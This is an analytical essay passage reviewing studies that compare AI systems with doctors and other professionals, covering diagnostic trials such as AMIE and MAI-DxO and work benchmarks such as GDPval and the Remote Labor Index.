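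Doctors do not normally consult by typing, so these comparisons put them at a disadvantage. In a newer trial, the doctors consulted by video. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) reports 300 consultations across 100 scenarios, in which 15 actors playing patients consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text or one of ten doctors by video. One part of the video system talks to the patient while a second plans what to ask next and a third watches and listens for signs such as visible distress. Another 20 doctors rated video AMIE on par with the ten doctors in history-taking, diagnosis, treatment plans and communication. They rated it higher at drawing out physical signs and guiding the actors through an examination.

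The trial is strong evidence that software can ask good questions, but weaker evidence about real patients, because an actor has learned the case and can answer any question about it. The trial also had to leave out conditions that actors can't simulate.

### AMIE with real patients

Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a consultation in five phases:

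1. AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It takes the history, choosing each question from the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. For a sore calf, say, it might be weighing a strained muscle against a blood clot, and a question about recent long journeys would help to separate them.
3. It tests its leading ideas, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
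4. It presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.
5. It answers the patient's remaining questions.

This version ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training. Its interviewing method came from its instructions, which the team refined with extensive feedback from clinicians.

Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among the top three for 73 patients and first for 55. Other doctors compared AMIE with the clinic's own clinicians without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment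 plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and most also had AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The clinicians' advantage in practicality and value supports the context claim, but giving AMIE access to records might close part of the gap.

The 90% figure may be too high, because AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses that researchers scored it against. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and for 52 patients the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's opinion without a confirming test. However, AMIE's accuracy remained high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

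The trial's conditions were also easier than those people face online. Clinic staff had already judged that none of the patients needed emergency care, so the trial could not test whether AMIE would send the right people to hospital. It excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and every patient needed a laptop or desktop computer. A doctor watched each conversation live and never had to stop one, but stepped in three times, once to rule out a possible emergency. Because every patient was due to see a clinician, nobody had to choose between AMIE's suggestions on their own, the step that hurt the Oxford participants' results most.

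This is substantial evidence against the framing claim. Ordinary patients described their own illnesses to software that chose the questions, and its list of possible diagnoses usually included the right one. Clinicians' expertise still shaped the interviews, but they contributed it while the system was being designed rather than during each conversation.

### Ordinary chatbots in 2026

Few people have access to AMIE, and ordinary chatbots still tend to give advice before asking questions. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested models close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four cases that opened with a vague message. One began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and the patient revealed only later that they had insulin-treated diabetes and had skipped a dose, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the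 first reply included home-care advice. For the vomiting patient, all three models gave advice that fitted food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. They did better when the opening sounded alarming, and all three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions.

The researchers then added a short instruction that named no diagnoses and told the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. The number of combinations with early home-care advice fell from nine to none, and every first reply now asked at least three useful questions. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply, which was the decisive question. This was a small demonstration with four scripted cases, and each combination ran once, but it suggests that part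 of the Oxford failure was due to the models' settings.

People also seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before it gives advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people put their own health questions to a standard Gemini chatbot and to a version that Google had tuned to ask for context, without telling them which was which. Participants rated the version that asked for context as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. These ratings don't show whether the advice was correct, since a patient can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

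Some results for newer products are worrying. An evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Hua and colleagues, found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. When family or friends in a case played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* notes that clinicians wrote the 60 test cases, so the missed emergencies cannot be explained by patients leaving out information.

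Few trials have yet tested newer systems with members of the public. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, was completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to its registry entry. It compared people using a DeepSeek model with people using internet search, but the results do not seem to have been published. In August 2026, Google was still running a randomised trial in the United States with the healthcare provider Included Health to test conversational AI on consenting patients in ordinary virtual care.

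## Medical diagnosis by AI alone, by doctors and by doctors using AI

In most experiments on diagnosis, doctors using AI have not done much better than the AI alone. If the framing and checking claims are right, they should do better, since doctors know which facts matter and can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. For the same reasons, doctors should do much better than the people without medical training in the Oxford trial if they use the same chatbots. Those people got little benefit, even though the chatbots could name the right condition when given the whole case.

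### Published cases and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the broadest comparison between AI alone and doctors. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

One experiment tested the model o1-preview on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases, called clinicopathological conferences, because they are hard and instructive, and researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of the cases and put it first in 52%. The model also chose the next test to order in 136 cases. Two doctors compared its choices with what the patient's own team had done and judged 87.5% of them correct. Some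 of the cases might have been in the model's training data, but its accuracy was 73.5% on cases published after that data ended and 79.8% on earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians select and tidy up cases like these, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate how well AI would cope with messy records. So they also used the health records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taking the text as it stood on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point o1, the older GPT-4o and two senior internal-medicine doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

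Two other senior doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table gives the share of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
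| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 of the 76 patients correctly, while the two doctors diagnosed 42 and 38 correctly. By admission, it led the better doctor by two patients, too small a difference to be meaningful in a group this size. The model's lead was widest at triage, when information was scarcest and people often expect judgment to matter most.

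The comparison was fair in that everyone read the same text, but the doctors could not see how ill the patient looked or hear how the patient was breathing, as they normally would. They were also internists, not emergency specialists. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues add that the main task in an emergency department is often to decide who needs treatment now and who can go home, rather than to name the disease.

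In another of their experiments, on 20 teaching cases, doctors gave full marks for written reasoning to 78 of o1-preview's 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 by senior doctors and 16 of 72 by junior ones. Yet o1-preview was not significantly better than the doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss at triage, so higher marks for written reasoning do not necessarily mean safer diagnosis.

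Brodeur and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already replaced the o1 models by the time the study came out. They expect newer models to do as well or better, so the results are probably a minimum for what AI can now do with a patient's notes. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, had no part in the study. He told NPR that the technology was "possibly ready for prime time", but that nobody yet knows how to fit it into clinical work in ways that improve care (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026).

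### A system that chooses its own questions and tests

Staff had already decided what to ask the emergency patients and taken notes. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, has to gather the facts itself. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, a doctor who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, said in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

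For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft preprint, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding around one tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or AI system then questions a "gatekeeper", a language model with the complete case file. The gatekeeper gives a finding only when asked for it, refuses vague requests and does not interpret results.

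MAI-DxO handles such a case with a single language model that plays five doctors in turn:

1. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every new finding.
2. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
3. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out.
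4. "Dr. Stewardship" argues for cheaper tests where they would tell the panel as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would tell it little.
5. "Dr. Checklist" makes sure that the tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.
6. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, commits to a diagnosis.
7. The gatekeeper supplies what the panel asked for, and the cycle starts again.

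Another model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts the answer as correct if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. Doctors who checked a sample of these grades mostly agreed with them, and when they disagreed, they usually thought the model had been too strict.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal became intoxicated after swallowing hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis after an estimated $3,431 of care. With the panel, the same model considered in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to something toxic in the hospital, because of when the symptoms began. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted to swallowing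 it. A test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

The system asked, without being prompted, whether the patient had drunk the hand sanitiser, which is the kind of question people associate with an experienced doctor. However, the gatekeeper always answers truthfully and in clinical language, whereas a real patient might deny drinking it, and the Oxford participants often left out the decisive symptom.

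The version of MAI-DxO described in *Science* in October 2026 runs on GPT-5. The researchers also added 325 emergency department cases, which are closer to what doctors usually see. According to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist doctors.

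### Why the doctors did so badly

The 2025 preprint had put the doctors' accuracy at only 20%, and the claim that the system is four times as accurate as doctors goes back to that figure. The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain it. The conditions explain a good deal:

- Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because they could have found the published cases and copied the answers.
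- Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist.
- The doctors could take as long as they liked, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent 11.8 minutes on each on average.
- The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult.

In the *Science* study, doctors scored 22% on the journal cases when barred from using textbooks and online references and 36% when allowed to use them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Access to references therefore closed about a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO. The system was still a little over twice as accurate as doctors with references on the journal cases, and about 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases.

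That is still a large lead, but only over individual generalists. Neither version of the study included specialists or a hospital team, and Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI should be measured against generalists, specialists or teams. The comparison is apt for a primary care doctor working alone in a remote area, but much less informative for a teaching hospital, where a generalist can easily consult a kidney specialist.

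The preprint's journal cases also include no healthy patients and no trivial complaints, so they cannot be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in somebody who has none. A doctor who sees forty people with headaches in a week has to avoid that mistake. The emergency cases partly fill this gap, although all of those patients were ill enough to be admitted.

### What this does to the framing claim

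MAI-DxO is strong evidence against the framing claim, at least in its simplest form. The system started with a few sentences about each case, chose what further information to request, and did better than doctors who could also request more.

A defender of the claim could reply that, as with AMIE, experts did the framing when they helped to design the system. Nori and colleagues' results help to test this, because they also ran ordinary models with only a short instruction to ask questions, order tests and then give a diagnosis. With that instruction, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly. The standard panel raised this to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain, but it cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average improvement across all the models was 11 percentage points. So the doctors' contribution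 to the design mattered most for weaker models, and for a strong one it mainly reduced unnecessary spending on tests.

The better reply is that the exercise had already framed each problem. Each case begins with a summary by someone who presumably knew the diagnosis. One opens with a man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and a hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%, which are the facts a well-informed person would pick from his record. The system was also told to find a diagnosis, while a doctor in a clinic must first work out whether a tired patient is ill, unhappy or overworked.

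### Doctors who use AI

None of these experiments gave doctors an AI assistant, but the 2024 trial that made this question famous did. Ethan Goh and colleagues, a team centred on Stanford University, gave 50 generalist doctors six previously unpublished diagnostic cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and half could use only those resources. The team later ran a similar trial on management, meaning what to do for the patient next, with 92 doctors and five cases. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on both sets of cases and give the earlier results alongside their own. The figures are median scores.

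| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 34% |

In diagnosis, access to GPT-4 hardly helped doctors, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using it. In patient management, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Ignoring the model mattered less there because it was not very good at the task either. A newer model, o1-preview, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the same management cases. Each experiment used only five or six cases, so the exact figures deserve little weight, and o1-preview's lead over the doctors in diagnosis was not quite statistically significant.

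Two members of the team offered *The New York Times* explanations for the gap in 2024. Adam Rodman said that the doctors tended to stick to their own diagnosis when the chatbot disagreed. Jonathan Chen said that many of them used it like a search engine, asking narrow questions, and that few realised they could paste in the entire case. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its prompt and included the entire case. So part of the gap came from poor use of the tool, and training might remove that part.

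The rest of the gap may be harder to remove, for reasons of simple arithmetic. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who reviews its answers can add something only in the other 10. If the doctor corrects five of those but also overrules the system in six cases where it was right, the total falls from 90 to 89. In general, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. The pair does better than the AI alone only if

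(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *w*

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its mistakes can change up to 21% of its right answers to wrong ones and still be more accurate than the AI alone. That limit is below 6% if the AI is right 90% of the time, and about 1.5% if it is right 97% of the time. As the AI improves, the doctor therefore has to be more selective about when to overrule it, and its remaining mistakes are probably the hardest to see.

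The same pattern appears outside medicine. A 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people using AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. Combining the two also tended to worsen results when the task was to make a decision and improve them when it was to create something, such as a text. The averages come mostly from older systems, but they suggest that better AI would make the problem worse on any task where AI already does better than people.

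### When the pair does better

Results for doctors using AI depend heavily on how the two work together. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT set up for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each made their own assessment, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, against 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The AI clearly helped the doctors in this study, but it is doubtful that the doctors improved on the AI's own performance.

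Zöller and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found a clearer advantage for people and AI together. They took more than 40,000 lists of diagnoses that doctors had written for 2,133 case descriptions and used a fixed rule to merge them with lists from five language models. The merged lists were more accurate than those from doctors alone or models alone, whether individual or combined. This was because doctors and models made different mistakes, so a right answer from one often made up for a miss by the other.

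The doctors in that study gave independent opinions, and a formula combined them with the AI's. No doctor decided whether to accept the AI's advice, so none could talk the group out of a right answer. The result supports keeping doctors involved in diagnosis as a source of second opinions, but not as supervisors who check the AI's work. The models were also at least a generation older than o1, and the gain could shrink if newer models stop making the mistakes that doctors catch.

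### The case for leaving the doctor out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to be better than doctors with or without AI. They limit the claim to medicine's cognitive work and name five tasks: getting the relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

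They argue that language models already rival or outperform doctors at all five tasks, and that the gap will probably grow because the models keep improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so doctors assigned to correct the AI's errors are likely to add more errors than they remove.

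Khosla's firm, Khosla Ventures, was an early investor in OpenAI and features the article on its website. Emanuel has also worked as a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. Both stand to gain if the idea catches on, much as the partners in the 11 professional firms stood to gain from the opposite idea. That is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, and the evidence is uneven.

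The last step of the argument is the best supported. It matches Vaccaro and colleagues' results, and the arithmetic above explains why we should expect it, but it does not always hold, since the merged lists of diagnoses beat the models alone. The premise that AI is already consistently better at all five tasks is weaker. It is now hard to dispute for diagnosis from a written case, but AMIE's treatment plans in the Boston trial were at best as good as the clinicians'. "Rival or outperform" covers both results, although only "outperform" would justify removing the doctor.

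### The replies

The article opposes the position of medical professional bodies. The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors, and the American College of Physicians holds that it should not replace their decisions. Both positions concern how doctors and patients ought to use AI, and both organisations represent doctors, who have a stake in the answer.

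In *A Giant Leap*, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, while care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". In diagnosis, the trials so far do not support that ranking. In Goh's trial, doctors using AI did worse than the AI alone, and in Everett's they did about as well. Wachter could still be right about care as a whole, which includes examining patients, persuading them to take their medicine and noticing when they are frightened. Care from AI alone would also be an improvement for people who now have no doctor.

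The most substantial objection is that many of the studies cited as evidence that AI can outperform doctors measure the process of care rather than its outcome. Sumant Ranji makes this objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, and adds that much of the evidence comes from simulated patients. Specialists in hospital quality distinguish between process, such as whether a doctor ordered the right test, and outcome, which is whether the patient got better. Ranji draws on decades of attempts to improve hospitals, which have often improved the process without improving the outcome.

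Ranji's example is a randomised trial in primary care clinics in Kenya, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which clinicians had support from a language model. Their records of diagnoses and treatment plans improved, but treatment failed just as often, so better records may not mean better results for patients. The trial does not count against Emanuel and Khosla, because it tested clinicians using AI and not AI alone. They could cite it as another case in which clinicians using AI did worse than hoped.

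Researchers also disagree somewhat about how well language models reason when a case is still open. In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, publicised by Mass General Brigham, Rao and colleagues concluded that the models are not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. According to M3 Global Research, they found that models settle on a diagnosis too early when several are still possible. Nori and colleagues saw o3 do the same in the hand sanitiser case, and addressed this by having the model argue against itself. That seems to have worked on their benchmark, but a standard chatbot given to hospital staff would not do this.

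Another objection is that clinicians had usually gathered the information the AI was given. In the emergency study, o1 read what a nurse had observed and what a doctor had chosen to write down. If the nurse had not noticed that the patient was confused, o1 could not have learned it from the notes. This is the context claim, and it holds up better in these studies than the claims about framing and checking. How long it will hold is less clear, since AMIE now conducts its own interviews by video, and a system with access to monitors and scans would depend less on anyone's notes.

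Microsoft's next study should test part of this. The company plans to have patients in the emergency waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess the same patients independently. Real people, who forget things and sometimes lie, would replace the gatekeeper. The study won't answer Ranji's question unless the researchers also track what happens to the patients afterwards.

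## Blind comparisons of AI and professionals on paid work

The medical trials tested one skill in one profession. Most professionals sell finished work, such as memos, budgets or drawings, and since 2025 researchers have compared AI versions of such work with professionals' versions. The two best-known comparisons give very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, the best model's work matched or beat the professional's in 84.9% of comparisons by April 2026. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, the figure for the best AI agent was 2.5% in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026.

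### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose members earn $3 trillion a year in total, including lawyers, accountants, nurses, pharmacists, film editors and private detectives. These are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that individually contribute more than 5% of American GDP.

A task then goes through five steps:

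1. A professional turns a piece of work from their own experience into a task. It consists of a written request, usually with reference files, and the finished document, spreadsheet or other deliverable. The task writers had at least four years' experience and averaged 14.
2. Other professionals review the task, five times on average. One of them confirms that a colleague in the same occupation could complete it with the information supplied.
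3. An AI model receives the request and the files and produces its own deliverable.
4. Another professional from that occupation sees the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, and ranks them.
5. The AI's work wins, ties or loses. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which it does not lose.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task in the subset three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Each comparison took a grader more than an hour on average.

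The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because OpenAI's models overused dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders also agreed with one another only about 71% of the time. Much professional work has no agreed answer to score against, so GDPval relies on the opinion of peers.

If two professionals are equally good, each wins as often as the other, so each one's win-or-tie rate is 50% plus half the share of ties. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, that would be 60%. A rate of 48% is therefore a little below a peer's, and a rate of 85% is well above it unless graders called most comparisons a tie.

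### From 47.6% to 84.9%

| Date | Best model with a published score | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| ICLR 2026 update | Not named | About 74% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The first figure is from the original paper, in which a rival's model beat OpenAI's. The second is the score Arora (2025) examined in *GDPVAL* when GPT-5.2 came out. The third is from a poster by Patwardhan and colleagues for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the last is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The same announcement lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%, so the rise was not confined to one company. It also lists GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of the top-scoring model, at only 82.3%, which suggests that differences of two or three points mean little.

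OpenAI has since moved to other measures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports GDPval-AA v2, which the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's tasks. It uses Elo ratings, where only the difference between two scores matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer its work about four times in five. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals 84.9% of the time, so later models probably do better, though Elo scores cannot be converted into that percentage. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks.

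Work that loses a GDPval comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts rated about 29% of them unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for instance by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. They preferred the AI's version in 23% of cases, and found roughly half acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2% that would have been catastrophic.

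In their written reasons, the graders cited factual errors in only 2 to 3% of all samples for each of the four leading models. Missing content, missing files and broken formatting hurt the models more. This is evidence against the idea that AI work typically looks good but is wrong underneath, though only to the extent that the graders could find the errors. In the hiring-test experiment, nobody whose notebook leaked the answer noticed the leak, and a GDPval grader who missed such a flaw would have recorded a win for the AI.

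### What the model receives before it starts

One published task is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a house, and the concierge has to write a guide to booking these stays. The guide must be a PDF for a specified audience, with screenshots and the club's branding. The task includes two files, one listing the steps for making a reservation and the other containing the screenshots.

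Writing a clear guide from this material takes skill, but others had already done much of the thinking. A manager had to decide that a written procedure would help, perhaps after noticing that staff were entering bookings inconsistently, and someone had to work out the steps. Under the 20-60-20 rule that the professional firms described, GDPval tests the middle 60%.

Graders rated 89% of the tasks in the subset as well specified, meaning that the instructions were as clear as those they would expect at work. This is a fair defence of the design, since many professionals do receive clear instructions from a boss or client. But OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. In the software contract example, GDPval would start after the lawyer had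 learned about the March deadline and chosen to write a memo about the cost of leaving early. The test also leaves out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or conversation with other people.

A high score is almost no evidence of whether AI can frame a task, because the professionals who wrote the tasks did the framing. It does show that once a task is framed, AI can often do the work to a standard that an experienced peer accepts. This matters because many junior professionals spend their days on tasks that someone else has framed.

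Patwardhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the context claim, in which they shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where in the files to find a particular figure, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, and struggled in particular to work out the context for itself.

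This supports the context claim, but less than it might appear. The files were still attached, so the model mostly lost guidance on where to find the facts, rather than the facts themselves. The researchers also did not give the shortened requests to a second professional, so the experiment cannot show how much better a person would have done. And GPT-5 is now several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, which GPT-5 failed to do. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, so rerunning the shortened tasks would be a better test. An even better one would use work whose context is scattered through a real organisation, as the research group Epoch AI has done with its own tasks.

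### What it costs to keep a reviewer

OpenAI's announcement says that models can complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts. The figure counts only the model's running time and price. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what happens when an expert reviews the AI's work and, if it is not good enough, does the task from scratch. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

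Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert takes to review its work, *w* the share of attempts that succeed, and *H* the time an expert needs to do the whole task. On the 220 tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the expected total is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

With AI, the work takes 44 minutes less than without it, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. This saves about a tenth of the expert's workday, even though the model is 90 times as fast as the expert.

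The saving grows as the success rate rises. The table below changes only the success rate and holds GPT-5's running time and the paper's review time constant.

| Success rate | Expected total | Speed compared with no AI | Share of the time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 467 minutes | 0.87 times | 23% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times | 30% |
| 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 325 minutes | 1.24 times | 34% |
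| 74% (ICLR update) | 219 minutes | 1.85 times | 50% |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 175 minutes | 2.3 times | 62% |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times | 96% |

Using AI wastes time when its success rate is below about 28%, because the expert reviews so much work that has to be redone. Above that rate, each extra percentage point saves about four minutes. A model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if the expert still reviewed everything.

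That limit matters for the argument about judgment because the formula includes an expert's review. Redoing the work took the most expert time at GPT-5's success rate, but review takes the most at GPT-5.5's. A firm that wants to save more has to review faster, review only some of the work, or stop reviewing. If it stopped reviewing at an 84.9% success rate, the time would fall from 175 minutes to about five, but roughly one piece in seven would go out worse than a professional's version, and nobody would know which. Whether that is tolerable depends on the work, since weak booking guides are a nuisance but weak contract memos could ruin a law firm.

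Some faults in the estimate make AI look worse than it is. An expert would usually correct a flawed draft instead of starting again, and many of the AI deliverables that lost were usable. The formula also leaves out the time needed to review human work. Other faults make AI look better than it is. The formula assumes that the reviewer never passes bad work or rejects good work, which the studies of doctors make hard to believe. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. The graders who supplied the 109-minute figure could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which a reviewer in an office would not have. I expect the balance between these faults to vary by field, with those that favor AI mattering more wherever a single error can do serious damage.

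### The Remote Labor Index

GDPval breaks professional work into tasks, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses entire projects of the kind that clients buy from freelancers. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. After removing unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including game development, architecture, product design, video and data analysis.

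Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the average was 28.9 hours and $633 because a few projects were very large.

Three evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The comparison is not blind, since the evaluators treat the professional's work as the reference and know that the other version came from an AI.

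In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on 2.1%, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were mostly the cheaper ones.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within about a year, the 2.5% was out of date as evidence that AI could not do professional work. The best model still fails on more than half of the projects, though, and the next two fail on almost four in five.

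### Why the agents failed, and what has probably changed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons from roughly 400 assessments. Many deliverables had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of the failures were crude. Agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, drawings made of basic shapes, and 3D views in which a house's appearance changed from one picture to the next. Hardly any of these were failures of professional judgment; a client with no training in architecture could see that the house had changed, for example.

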